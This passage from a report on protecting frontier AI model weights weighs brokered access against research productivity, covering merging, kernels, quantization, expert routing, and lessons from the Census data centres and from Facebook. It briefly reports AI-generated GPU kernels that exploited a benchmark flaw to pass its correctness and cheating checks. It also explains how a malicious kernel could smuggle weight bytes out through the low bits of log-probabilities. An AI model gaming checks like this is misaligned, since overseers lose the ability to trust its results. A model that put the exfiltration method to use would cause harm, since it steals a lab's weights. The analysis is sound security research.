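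The service can delete each of the 28 models after testing it and keep only the recipe, a few hundred bytes listing the parents, the coefficients and the merging method. Anyone with permission can then rebuild the model, provided the parents still exist. Keeping the parents is often the larger expense. The 32 checkpoints behind a trillion-parameter average take up 64 TB. A lab can reduce this expense by storing fewer checkpoints. Over a window of 80 billion tokens, Tian and colleagues got a score of 63.6 with 16 checkpoints, 63.4 with four, and 60.3 with one.

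The number of evaluations rises quickly when researchers choose which models to include. Twelve checkpoints can form 4,083 different groups of two or more, so *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* tested a random sample. Building a greedy soup from 72 models takes 72 evaluations to rank them and 71 more to test adding each remaining model.

Trying many merges also makes it easy to choose one that scored well by chance. With only 50 tasks, chance could explain much of the gap between the agent's scores of 12 and 5. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) acknowledges the related problem of using the same validation signal to rank checkpoints and to decide which merge to report. A merge service could reduce the problem by reserving a second test for the chosen model.

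Every merge the service stores is another complete model to protect, and it may be the best one the lab has. Nvidia saved a checkpoint about every 25 billion tokens, or roughly 1,000 over the run, and could evaluate three averages at each. Storing all the averages would have added nearly 3,000 models, taking up more than 700 TB at 16 bits a weight.

Like a weight difference, a merge can reveal one of its parents. Someone who has model A and an equal average of A and B can recover B, apart from rounding error, by doubling the averaged weights and subtracting A's. A merge should therefore have the same level of protection as its most sensitive parent.

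The service can record most of what a lab needs to keep track of these models. *Access Sets Matter* (2026) describes MergePipe, a system designed to limit how much data a merge reads. For each merged checkpoint, MergePipe produces a manifest of the changed blocks and the models they came from. A lab would also want every entry to have an owner and an expiry date. The owner should be a person even when an agent ordered the merge, so that someone can say whether the lab still needs the model. Most models from a sweep could expire within days, while one chosen for post-training would get a later date. Without owners and expiry dates, even brokered merges could pile up until they were as hard to account for as unregistered ones.

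## Kernel optimization and quantization

Performance engineers usually try to make the same model run faster by changing the code that runs it, whereas merging checkpoints changes the model's weights. Much of their work is on kernels, low-level programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator chip. They also use quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to fewer bits. With some important exceptions, published measurements support Shlegeris's view, in the Redwood Research post, that early checkpoints are enough for most of this work but perhaps not for quantization.

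### What a kernel engineer does

An engineer writes a kernel, compiles it for a particular chip, and runs it under a profiler, a tool that records how long each part takes and where the chip waits for data. The engineer then compares the output with that of a slower, trusted version. Small differences are normal, because adding numbers in another order or at lower precision changes the rounding. *KernelShift* (2026), a benchmark for this work, sets separate error tolerances for different operations and number formats. If the kernel is too slow or too inaccurate, the engineer edits it and tries again, perhaps dozens of times in a day.

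It also matters which kernel the engineer works on. If an operation takes up a share $s$ of the running time and a new kernel makes it $\sigma$ times as fast, the total time falls by

$$s\left(1-\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) uses this formula to show why a faster kernel may save little time overall. A kernel that is 1.25 times as fast cuts total running time by 8% if its operation took up 40% of that time, but by only 0.6% if it took up 3%. To choose which kernels to optimize, an engineer needs a trace of a real workload, which lists the operations, their shapes and how long each took. A trace contains no weights, so a broker could release one.

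### Why random weights usually work

Multiplying an $N \times K$ matrix by a $K \times M$ matrix produces $NM$ numbers, each of which takes about $K$ multiplications and $K$ additions. The total is $F = 2MNK$ operations, the figure that *Multi-Level Modeling of Large Language Model Inference Latency and Energy* (2026) uses to predict running time. At $b$ bytes per number, the chip also has to move at least

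$$B = b\,(NK + KM + NM)$$

bytes between its memory and its arithmetic units. If the chip can do $P$ operations and move $\beta$ bytes per second, the multiplication can't take less than

$$T = \max\left(\frac{F}{P},\ \frac{B}{\beta}\right)$$

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) scores kernels against this kind of limit. None of these quantities depends on the values in the matrices.

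The table applies the formula to a weight matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, stored at 16 bits per number, on an illustrative chip that does $10^{15}$ operations and moves 4 TB of data each second.

| Tokens processed together | Operations | Data moved | Time for arithmetic | Time to move data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.1 trillion | 403 MB | 1,100 microseconds | 101 microseconds |
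| 1 | 134 million | 134 MB | 0.13 microseconds | 34 microseconds |

Much of the appeal of quantization is that it reduces the time spent fetching weights. When a chip processes one token, it spends nearly all its time fetching weights, so storing them in 8 bits instead of 16 would roughly halve the processing time. With 8,192 tokens, the bottleneck is arithmetic instead.

Engineers already rely on shapes in practice. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) describes matrix kernels for Meta's own AI chip, tested on shapes and number formats from production models. The engineers wrote several variants, and a fixed set of rules picks one for each multiplication. *KernelShift* takes its cases from an ordinary language model run on 200 prompts, recording the shapes of the model's operations and keeping at most 20 varied cases for each family. The chip company Furiosa matches its compiled kernels to a model's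 architecture settings, such as width and number of attention heads, so customers can use the same compiled files for any fine-tuned version.

Engineers can test performance on a stand-in that has the protected model's architecture and full size but random weights. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia et al., 2026) reports that sending data between chips during a computation can slow the computation by more than the overlap saves. Timing each kernel alone would miss this slowdown, but running the stand-in on the whole cluster could reveal it. Using a stand-in keeps the protected model's weights secret, though it still exposes the architecture.

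### When the values change the speed

Tao and colleagues discovered by accident that random weights are safer than arbitrary ones for speed tests. They were comparing two ways of sending tokens to experts, and one appeared to make the expert multiplications faster. But one test had used normally distributed random weights, while the other had used whatever was already in the chip's memory. The advantage disappeared once both tests used the same kind of weights.

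They then timed two multiplications on an Nvidia B300 chip, changing only the weight values. The grouped version does eight multiplications in one call, as a mixture-of-experts layer does.

| Weight values | Grouped multiplication | Single multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed | 31.1 ms | 24.7 ms |
| Uniformly distributed | 31.7 ms | 25.8 ms |
| Same size, random sign | 26.0 ms | 24.2 ms |
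| All the same | 20.6 ms | 24.4 ms |
| All zero | 18.9 ms | 19.4 ms |

An engineer who filled the matrices with zeros would underestimate the time of the grouped multiplication by 39%. Each figure is the median of only five timings from one run, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The test shows that zeros are a bad substitute, but it did not include trained weights, so it does not measure how good a substitute normally distributed weights are. A comparison with any trained checkpoint, including a public one, would help to measure that.

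Power is a plausible explanation. Changing a bit in a chip's circuits takes energy, and processing repetitive data changes fewer bits. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022), power use on an older Nvidia chip, the A100, varied by up to 67% when the same multiplication used different values. The multiplication was also about 4% slower with random values than with constant ones. A chip lowers its clock speed when it reaches its power limit. Tao and colleagues saw this in a separate test with very large matrices, where the clock speed fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz and throughput fell by 15%. They hadn't recorded power or clock speed when they varied the weights, so they couldn't confirm the cause. They recommend loading identical weights in every comparison, or at least generating them in the same way from the same random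 seed.

### Expert routing

A mixture-of-experts model's speed depends much more on training than a dense model's does, because its learned router decides how much work each GPU gets. When the experts are spread over many GPUs, a layer finishes only when the busiest GPU does. *A Per-Step Load-Balancing Engine for Expert-Parallel MoE Serving* (Li, Wang and So, 2026) reports the average GPU's load as a fraction of the busiest GPU's for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 128 experts per layer. The fraction would be 1 with perfect balance, but it averaged 0.42 on 16 GPUs and 0.24 on 64. An engineer who assumed an even spread over 64 GPUs would therefore underestimate how long the expert computation takes by a factor of about four.

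Estimating the imbalance between GPUs accurately in mixture-of-experts models requires real text as well as trained weights. Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Overhead in Dispatch Operations*, ran random tokens and real text through five open models. Random tokens overstated the imbalance by up to 2.35 times. Making some tokens much more common than others, as in real language, made the estimates worse.

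Early checkpoints can also be misleading. *Mellum2 Technical Report* compares a design that processes every token with one that drops tokens when an expert receives more than 1.5 times its fair share. Early in training, steps took about 15% longer with the first design. The gap nearly closed as the router learned to balance the load, so an engineer with only an early checkpoint might have rejected the better design.

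A broker can solve most of this problem by recording how many tokens each expert receives. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 48 layers and two bytes per count, the counts take up 12 KB for each step of text generation. A thousand steps would take 31 hours to send out at RAND's example rate of 400 KB an hour. The engineer could then replay the counts on a model with random weights. Li and colleagues similarly tested load-balancing methods on routing they had recorded from open models.

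### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation by having a small draft model propose several tokens. The large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first rejection, plus one token of its own. If it accepts draft token $i$ with probability $a_i$, given that it accepted the earlier ones, the average number of tokens from a pass with three draft tokens is

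$$L = 1 + a_1 + a_1a_2 + a_1a_2a_3$$

$L$ is 2.95 if every token has an acceptance rate of 0.8, and 1.88 if the rate is 0.5. If drafting and checking together take 1.3 times as long as generating one token normally, the speedups are 2.3 and 1.4, respectively.

Acceptance depends on how well the draft model predicts the large one, so it can't be measured with random weights. An early checkpoint may give a misleading result because its text differs from the final model's. *SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that random prompts distort acceptance even with the right weights. Sometimes the model identifies the prompt as noise and gives a stock reply, which is easy to predict and inflates acceptance. At other times it picks up on one word and writes about an arbitrary subject, which usually lowers acceptance.

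The engineer can measure speed and acceptance rates on different machines. Abramovich and colleagues estimate speedups for particular subjects by combining acceptance rates with separately measured step times. Similarly, an engineer could time the steps on a stand-in, with realistic routing if the model has experts, and ask a broker for the acceptance rates, which would be three numbers for three draft tokens.

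### How one outlier spoils a group

A common way to quantize a group of numbers is to divide them all by one scale, round the results to integers, and store the integers with the scale. Four bits can hold the integers from −7 to 7 (leaving one code unused), so for numbers $x_i$ the scale and the recovered values are

$$s = \frac{\max_i |x_i|}{7}, \qquad \hat{x}_i = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x_i}{s}\right)$$

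In the group 0.31, −0.52, 0.70, 0.18 and −0.64, the largest number is 0.70, so the scale is 0.1 and quantization changes each number by at most 0.04. Adding a sixth number, 14, raises the scale to 2. Dividing 0.70 by 2 gives 0.35, which rounds to zero, and the other four original numbers also round to zero.

| Original | 4 bits, without the outlier | 4 bits, with the outlier | 8 bits, with the outlier |
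|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| −0.52 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 0.18 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.22 |
| −0.64 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.66 |
| 14 | – | 14 | 14 |

Eight bits allow integers up to 127, which is enough to keep the small numbers, though less accurately. A simple error check can miss the damage at 4 bits because the lost values are small compared with 14. The whole group's error, measured by the square root of the summed squares, is therefore only 8%.

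Random weights rarely produce this problem. The largest of 8,192 normally distributed numbers is usually about four times their standard deviation, and when it sets the scale, only about 22% of them round to zero at 4 bits. In the example, the outlier is 27 times the typical size of the other numbers. Large trained models often have a few activation channels with values far above the rest, and extreme values can appear and disappear during training, as Kimi K2's attention logits did. An early checkpoint may therefore have milder or worse outliers than the finished model.

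Newer formats give each small block of numbers its own scale, so an outlier reduces precision only within its own block. Tao and colleagues train with one of these formats, MXFP8, which uses 8 bits per number. Someone still has to check how well the finished model works.

Much of that checking can go through a broker. To choose scales, a researcher mainly needs the largest activation in each channel. For the 100-layer example model, with 16,384 channels per layer and two bytes per value, these maxima total 3.3 MB, or eight hours of output. The researcher can test a kernel outside on artificial data with the same maxima, then ask the broker to quantize the real model in a standard format and return its test scores. Inventing a new rounding method takes more access, because the method has to run on the real weights and the inventor may want to see which layers it damaged. The quantized model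 also has to stay inside, because a thief would prefer the cheaper 4-bit copy.

### Faults that tests miss

Extreme values can also break a kernel outright. To turn logits into proportions, an attention kernel computes $e^x$ for each logit $x$ and divides by the total. The usual 32-bit format can hold numbers up to about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, which $e^x$ exceeds once $x$ passes 88.7. Well-written kernels avoid this by first subtracting the largest logit from all of them. A kernel without that step would pass tests on a random model whose logits stay below 10, then fail on a model whose logits reach 100. An engineer could catch the mistake with invented logits, but only if they thought to try values that large.

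Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes in unusual detail three faults in the software that runs its models. The faults overlapped in August and September 2025 and made Claude's answers worse.

| Fault | Began | First fix | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | 4 September | Worse answers for up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour |
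| Wrong settings on servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code |
| A change to token selection exposed a compiler bug | 25–26 August | 4 September | The most probable token sometimes dropped out |

The third fault began with rounding. The models computed token probabilities at 16 bits, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. For example, probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005 are distinct at 32 bits, but both round to 0.4004 in the 16-bit format Anthropic used. Different steps could therefore pick different tokens as the most probable, and the program sometimes discarded the right one. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to fix the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug. The program's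 fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the three faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its test scores barely changed. The faults also caused different symptoms on different hardware, and engineers had no clear way to connect complaints with recent software changes. The compiler bug was especially hard to diagnose because its behaviour depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

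Anthropic's access controls also slowed the diagnosis. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the company's explanation that privacy and security controls limit when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore couldn't examine many of the failures they needed to reproduce. The postmortem gives no estimate of the delay, and the controls covered user data rather than weights. The case shows that restricting access can delay a diagnosis, but not how much delay a weight broker would add.

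Access to weights might not have helped much with the compiler bug. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes an outside engineer, Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. A test that compared the approximate method with an exact one, using random scores and many batch sizes, might have found the bug without a model. Anthropic has since switched to the exact method, which is slightly slower.

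### Kernels inside the enclave

A matrix multiplication kernel has to read the protected weights even if the engineer who wrote it never does, so a malicious kernel could copy them. Suppose the last kernel before the output hides one byte of stolen weights in the lowest 8 bits of each 4-byte log-probability. Each value would change by at most about 0.003%, which most error tolerances would allow. The reinforcement learning run in the earlier example returned a billion log-probabilities, enough to carry 1 GB of stolen data. 500 such runs would leak a 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model.

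The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires signatures on the compiled code for each operation. Reviewing only the source code would not be enough, because a compiler can introduce its own faults, as Anthropic found. The draft also bans interactive coding in the enclave, so a kernel that took 30 attempts there would need 30 reviews and signatures.

Using random weights mostly removes the conflict. The draft allows rapid experiments with unreviewed code elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments with limited privileges. An engineer could make all 30 attempts there, on the same type of chip, and submit only the last one. If the compiled kernel depends only on the architecture, as Furiosa's do, one signature could also cover every later fine-tune. But the lab would have to sign each kernel variant for each shape and number format, and software could no longer compile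 new kernels inside the enclave while a model is running.

The exceptions would still cause delays, because an engineer debugging a fault that appears only with the real weights would have to submit every test program for approval. Routing counts, activation maxima and acceptance rates reduce the number of such cases, provided the lab has already approved programs to collect them.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest merging operations into fused kernels as a defence against leaks. Engineers already write fused kernels for speed, because intermediate results don't have to go back to memory. A lab can adopt them without waiting for chip makers to add new protections, though Thiergart and colleagues warn in their draft that they may make the software more complex. Tao and colleagues tried a single large kernel for mixture-of-experts layers and decided not to adopt it. Their goal was speed, but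 their experience suggests that a lab may struggle to fuse everything it wants to verify.

### Kernels written by AI

AI systems now write some of these kernels. Tao and colleagues used AI tools to help develop the kernels and other code for their training software, but remained responsible for checking the results. The software supports a 1.2-trillion-parameter model on 512 GPUs at 858 trillion useful operations per second per GPU.

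Automatic checks alone can be too weak. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* describes two kernels that exploited a flaw in a widely used benchmark to pass both its numerical test and its test for cheating. A lab that signed every kernel with a passing score could let a faulty or malicious one run next to its weights. In the same study, with the same hardware and prompts, the same model solved 0% of problems on the first attempt in CUDA, Nvidia's low-level language, and 10.7% in Triton, a simpler one. That comparison doesn't measure what the strongest models can do.

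An AI agent can edit and profile kernels far more often than a person can, so the number of kernels awaiting review could grow quickly. With random weights, the agent could test hundreds of versions overnight outside the enclave, and reviewers would need to examine only the version the lab wanted to use.

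## What brokering costs researchers

A researcher who studies the protected model itself needs the broker at every step, while an engineer who can test a kernel on random weights needs it only at the end of a project. Relying on the broker this often may hinder the researcher's work in several ways.

| Cost | Cause | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval | Someone reviews each new program | Approving a program once for many uses |
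| Network round trips | The researcher's code and the model run on different machines | Moving the code closer to the model |
| Lost interactive debugging | The researcher can't pause a program and inspect its memory | Reproducing the fault on an open model |
| Missing operations | The service has no function for the experiment | Adding functions, or accepting new programs |
| Idle compute | Chips stay reserved while a person waits | Lending the chips to other jobs |
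| Hidden errors | The researcher sees a summary but not the data behind it | Checking against an independent source |

Round trips are often the smallest burden of brokering. Suppose each training step needs two round trips of 50 milliseconds each. They add 1% to a ten-second step, but they double the length of a step that takes a tenth of a second, as one might on a very small model.

The cost of idle compute depends on how the lab schedules its chips. If a researcher keeps 1,000 chips reserved during a one-day review, the wait costs $48,000 at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. If other jobs can use the chips in the meantime, the wait costs almost nothing. A stalled pretraining run is expensive because it may occupy most of a cluster.

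The effect of losing debugging access is harder to estimate because nobody knows beforehand how long a fault will take to find. At RAND's highest security level, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical production problem. Anthropic's engineers had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when privacy controls limited which failing conversations they could read. Lacking an operation that the research needs can be worse than any delay, since it may end the project.

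### Forty steps in a row

Suppose a researcher wants to find out why a model gives a particular wrong answer. The study takes 40 steps, and each depends on the result of the one before. Each step takes ten minutes to code, run and read, so the study takes 400 minutes, less than one working day. If every step needs a new program and approval takes until the next working day, the same study takes 40 working days, or eight weeks.

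Ordinary mistakes increase the difference. If one program in five has a bug and needs another review, the study takes 50 working days on average. Without reviews, the same bugs would add 100 minutes.

The researcher can do other work while waiting, so the lab doesn't lose eight weeks of labour. But to fill an eight-hour day with ten-minute steps, the researcher would have to run 48 such studies at once, far more than a person can keep track of.

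Many steps may not need new code. If each step takes $w$ of work, each review takes $r$, and only $m$ of the $n$ steps need a new program, the total time is roughly

$$T = nw + mr$$

If 30 of the 40 steps reuse approved functions with different settings, the study needs ten reviews and takes about 11 working days. A lab can therefore save a lot of time by approving functions with adjustable settings.

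The researcher could also put several steps into one program, with instructions for what to do after each result. If each step has three possible results, and each result calls for a different next step, a two-step program must contain four experiments: the first and three possible follow-ups. Only one path runs, so this wastes no computing time, but someone has to write and review all of them.

| Steps per program | Reviews | Experiments to write and review |
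|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 10 | 400 |
| 5 | 8 | 968 |
| 8 | 5 | 16,400 |

Researchers can wait less by planning follow-up experiments for each result they expect. With three expected results per experiment, planning two steps ahead halves the wait but doubles the work, because it takes four experiments instead of two. Planning eight steps ahead would take 3,280 experiments, more than any reviewer could read in a day. The method also fails whenever a result is not one of the three expected, which happens often in exploratory work.

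### The dispute over productivity

No lab appears to have published a measurement of how much this kind of friction slows its research, so for now the debate relies mostly on expert opinion. OpenAI reported serious costs and delays after it tightened its research environments in August 2026, but gave no percentage. Anthropic has run real workloads in prototype isolated environments to measure the loss of productivity, and its results would be the most useful evidence if it released them.

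RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four who had previously worked at such companies. The experts disagreed about whether to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, and whether limits on output would harm legitimate research. RAND doesn't say how many took each side. It says the most controversial measures at its two highest security levels were those likely to hurt productivity, collaboration and culture, and that estimates of their costs and benefits varied widely.

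In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues that a company that sharply increases security on its own will slow its research and its products. If fewer employees can reach the weights, fewer can contribute to the project, and if the company also divides up information, fewer people will look at each problem. A measure that halved the speed of research, or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a competitor, would be untenable. He thinks most individual measures would be far less disruptive than that, but adopting them all at once would be very disruptive.

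The size of the slowdown matters a lot in a close race. If a company is three months ahead and its rival doesn't slow down, slowing to half speed erases the lead in six months, while a 5% slowdown takes five years to do so.

To share the expense, Brundage suggests that governments and philanthropists could pay for open, well-documented software that lets employees query and fine-tune a model without being able to take it. He also suggests worked examples for common combinations of models and chips, which companies could adapt. Security tools can become more convenient as they improve. For example, single sign-on, which gives employees one login for many services, is both safer and easier than a separate password for each. Brundage admits that nobody knows how quickly the cost of protecting weights would fall.

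In the Redwood Research post, Shlegeris is more optimistic about what researchers will accept. He used to think training services were too inflexible for anyone to choose them over direct access. After seeing Tinker, he expects researchers to want such a service even when they could load the model themselves, just as they already prefer a central inference server to hosting their own.

A shared service can also save compute by batching, or processing several users' requests together. On the illustrative chip from the discussion of kernels, fetching one large weight matrix takes 34 microseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.13 microseconds. The chip can therefore process about 250 tokens in roughly the time it needs for one. A researcher working alone may not have 250 tokens ready, but a service with many users usually will. The saving extends to adapters on a shared base model,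 but not to training all the weights.

Brundage and Shlegeris disagree less than this suggests. Like Shlegeris, Brundage believes that almost all uses of AI, including those by researchers at the companies, don't need direct access to weights, and the software he wants governments to fund would do much the same job as Tinker. Neither estimates how much brokering would hinder researchers whose work does not fit such a service, like the one whose work has 40 dependent steps.

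A lab that wants to protect its ideas as well as its weights has to restrict far more people. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's five security levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. Some of these ideas fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so a broker can't contain them. A lab that worries only about weights can safely leave architecture ablations outside the broker, but those ablations produce this kind of knowledge.

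| Level | Examples of restrictions |
|---|---|
| 3 | No personal devices for AI research; controls on copying text and capturing screens; formal compartments that limit who knows what |
| 4 | No AI coding assistants that run elsewhere; reviews of publications; remote work only from approved places; strict rules on foreign travel |
| 5 | No remote work on the protected ideas; no one may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments; living quarters on site |

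Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the third level to start noticeably constraining daily work. They consider the ban on belonging to two compartments especially hard on AI research, because researchers often combine ideas from several areas. The ban on outside coding assistants would cripple most companies now that AI writes so much code, but a frontier lab could run its own model inside the secure network.

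The experts consulted mostly agreed that the strictest measures were necessary for high security and very costly, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost to a given organization. Most of them came from security, and only one of the 20 workshop exercise participants had expertise in AI research. Their views are therefore better evidence about threats than about how much the measures would slow research.

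### What outside researchers gave up

Academics who study commercial AI models have worked through restricted interfaces for years. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed 12 AI researchers and examined 66 safety papers to see what access the research needed. The experience of these outsiders is only an analogy for that of a lab's own staff, because the interfaces of 2023 offered much less than Tinker does and outsiders can't ask a colleague how a model was trained.

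The table counts the papers by research area and by how the researchers accessed the model. "Internal" means they or their organization built the model.

| Area | All papers | Interface only | Internal | Open model | Several routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 25 | 0 | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| Alignment | 19 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Robustness | 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

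None of the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability relied on an interface alone, while a third of the evaluation papers did. This fits the idea that missing operations affect some fields much more than others. But the counts don't show that the other papers needed full access, since researchers who have it will use it. The counts also omit abandoned projects.

Seven of the 12 researchers interviewed, all of them academics, said that access could decide which projects they pursued. One said a laboratory had passed over whole projects to avoid the restrictions. Another wanted to study how models respond to fine-tuning but had no practical way to fine-tune one. Open models did not always help, because the largest were expensive to run and still lacked some of the abilities the researchers wanted to study.

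Eight of the 12 researchers complained about missing information. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who tried to explain a model's odd behaviour on the assumption that its developer had trained it with human feedback. After publication, several credible sources told the researcher that this was wrong, which made the proposed explanations irrelevant. The developer could have prevented the mistake with a sentence about the model's training, whereas extra computing time would not have helped. An internal broker can easily prevent such mistakes by attaching a training history to every checkpoint.

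### Economists and the Census data centres

Economists provide the best numbers on restricted access. The US Census Bureau holds confidential records on individual people and businesses. For most of the past three decades, outside economists could analyse them only at the bureau's headquarters or in one of its research data centres. The data stay on the bureau's servers, the researcher works at a monitored terminal, and officials review every result before it leaves. RAND's isolated room for work on model weights would operate similarly.

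The bureau and its partners opened 31 centres between 1994 and 2019. Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, used the openings to measure the effect of having a centre nearby. They followed 10,060 economists who do empirical work and compared those whose universities gained a centre with those elsewhere. Their basic equation is

$$y_{ijt} = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{Post}_{jt} + \mu_i + \delta_t\omega_j + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

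Here $y_{ijt}$ is the number of papers that economist $i$ at university $j$ published in year $t$, and $\mathrm{Post}_{jt}$ changes from 0 to 1 when the economist gains a local centre. The term $\mu_i$ accounts for how productive each economist usually is, and $\delta_t\omega_j$ accounts for trends among universities of similar rank. The constant $\alpha$ is the baseline, $\beta$ is the effect of the centre, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is the error term.

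A local centre added about 0.006 papers a year that used the confidential data. That is a small number, but it more than doubled the average of 0.005. Publications in leading journals rose by 0.023 a year from an average of 0.126, or 18%. Theoretical economists, who have no use for the data, showed no effect. Output was also flat before the centres opened, which makes it less likely that the bureau chose universities that were already improving.

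Most of the 18% effect came from economists who had not used the data themselves but learned from colleagues' work, took up related questions and adopted similar methods. When Nagaraj and Tranchero left out everyone who had used the data, the effects shrank by only 21% to 25%. If the same happens in a lab, restricting a method to a few people may also slow down others who would have learned from them.

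The study also measures only the burden of travel, because a new centre shortens the journey but everyone still needs an approved project and a background check. According to the Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, researchers should allow at least three to four months for clearance before starting. An internal broker would remove the journey for most people, so the results apply best to a secure room that researchers have to visit.

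Even short journeys deter researchers. Use of the data more than halved at a distance of 50 miles. Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026) report in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* that, according to one administrator, a one-hour commute was enough to stop a researcher from ever applying. They found that only 589 of 91,570 papers published from 1991 to 2019 used the data. The bureau also offers anonymized samples and artificial data, but they consider these an imperfect substitute, just as a small open model can be for a protected one.

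Established researchers coped better. Of the papers based on the confidential data, 59% had an author who had already published in one of the top five journals, compared with 38% of other papers. Economists with grants could hire assistants, get them cleared and send them to the centre. Most users who were more than five miles from the centre had outside funding. In a lab, a large team could similarly assign someone to handle reviews, while a new employee with an untested idea might drop it or be tempted to keep an unregistered copy of the weights.

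### The missing half of Facebook's users

Researchers know when they are being delayed, but an error in data they can't inspect may go unnoticed for years, as one did in a project between Facebook and academics who study misinformation.

In February 2020, the project released a large dataset of counts showing how often people had viewed, clicked and shared web links. The organizers estimated that they had processed about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of raw data (Price, 2020, *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*). The academics received only the counts, and only for links that users had shared publicly at least 100 times.

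In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the US figures in the data it gave researchers left out everyone whose political leanings it couldn't detect, about half of its US users. Researchers had already used the data in numerous studies, according to *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021). The error wasn't apparent from the dataset alone. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found it by comparing the restricted data with figures Facebook had published that August, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*.

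Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, repeated an earlier analysis with the corrected figures. They compared estimates of the share of link clicks that went to fake news in December 2018, using Facebook's data and a representative panel of internet users.

| Data | Clicks that went to fake news |
|---|---|
| Panel, all links followed from Facebook | 2.5% |
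| Panel, only links included in Facebook's dataset | 7% |
| Facebook's dataset, corrected | 7% |
| Facebook's dataset, with half the users missing | 10% |

The missing users raised the estimate from 7% to 10%. The rule about 100 public shares distorted it more, raising it from 2.5% to 7%, because people share fake news publicly more often than other links they see. Researchers knew about that rule and could use the panel to test its effect, but they had no reason to test for the missing users, since Facebook itself hadn't noticed the omission.

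A broker could make the same kind of mistake. If a service that averages activations accidentally skipped half the texts, the average might still look normal. The service should return the number of texts and tokens it processed with each result. Researchers could also run the service's function on a small open model and compare the result with their own calculation. These checks release almost no data. A broker can also repeat a calculation on request, whereas Facebook's academic partners could not repeat calculations on the raw data.

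### When AI agents run the experiments

AI agents don't get bored during a one-day review, and a group of them could easily keep 48 studies going at once. A lab could then get as many results per day as before, although each 40-step study would still take eight weeks. The delay would matter little for a broad survey of possible improvements, but it would be a serious problem for engineers who need to fix a failing training run.

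Reviewers would have more trouble keeping up with agents. If 100 agents worked around the clock and each completed a step every ten minutes, they would complete 14,400 steps a day. If a quarter of those steps needed new code, as in the version of the 40-step study with ten reviews, the agents would submit 3,600 programs a day. The lab would need 180 reviewers, each checking 20 programs a day. Agents could also write the 400 experiments needed to plan four steps ahead, but reviewers would then have ten times as much code to check. The lab would probably have to automate much of the review or offer functions flexible enough that most steps wouldn't need new code.

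Shlegeris expects labs to put more effort into computational efficiency as AI automates research and makes research labour cheaper, which would make any inefficiency in a training service a stronger argument against it. At the assumed $2 per chip-hour, a 2% overhead would cost a lab with 100,000 chips $35 million a year. He doesn't know whether a service like Tinker wastes compute overall, since its round trips and lack of flexibility waste some but batching saves some.

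Agents also make it easy to request experiments that take a lot of compute to run. A broker can help because every request passes through it. It can charge each project for the compute it uses, and if two agents ask for the same measurement on the same checkpoint, it can return the stored result to the second agent.

A lab could avoid most of the waiting by running an agent inside the weight enclave, where it could read terabytes of activations, decide what to try next and send out a one-page report. But the SL5 draft bans interactive coding in the enclave, which would rule this out, and the agent would have the raw access to the weights that the lab had taken away from its researchers.

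## Unregistered copies and other workarounds

A researcher who expects to wait a day for each approval has a good reason to keep the checkpoint from the last job. If that file isn't in the lab's register of approved copies, it is a shadow copy. So is anything unregistered that is derived from the weights, such as a compressed version. The researcher may have had permission for the original job and no intention of stealing the weights. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people who mean no harm but make mistakes or have poor security habits.

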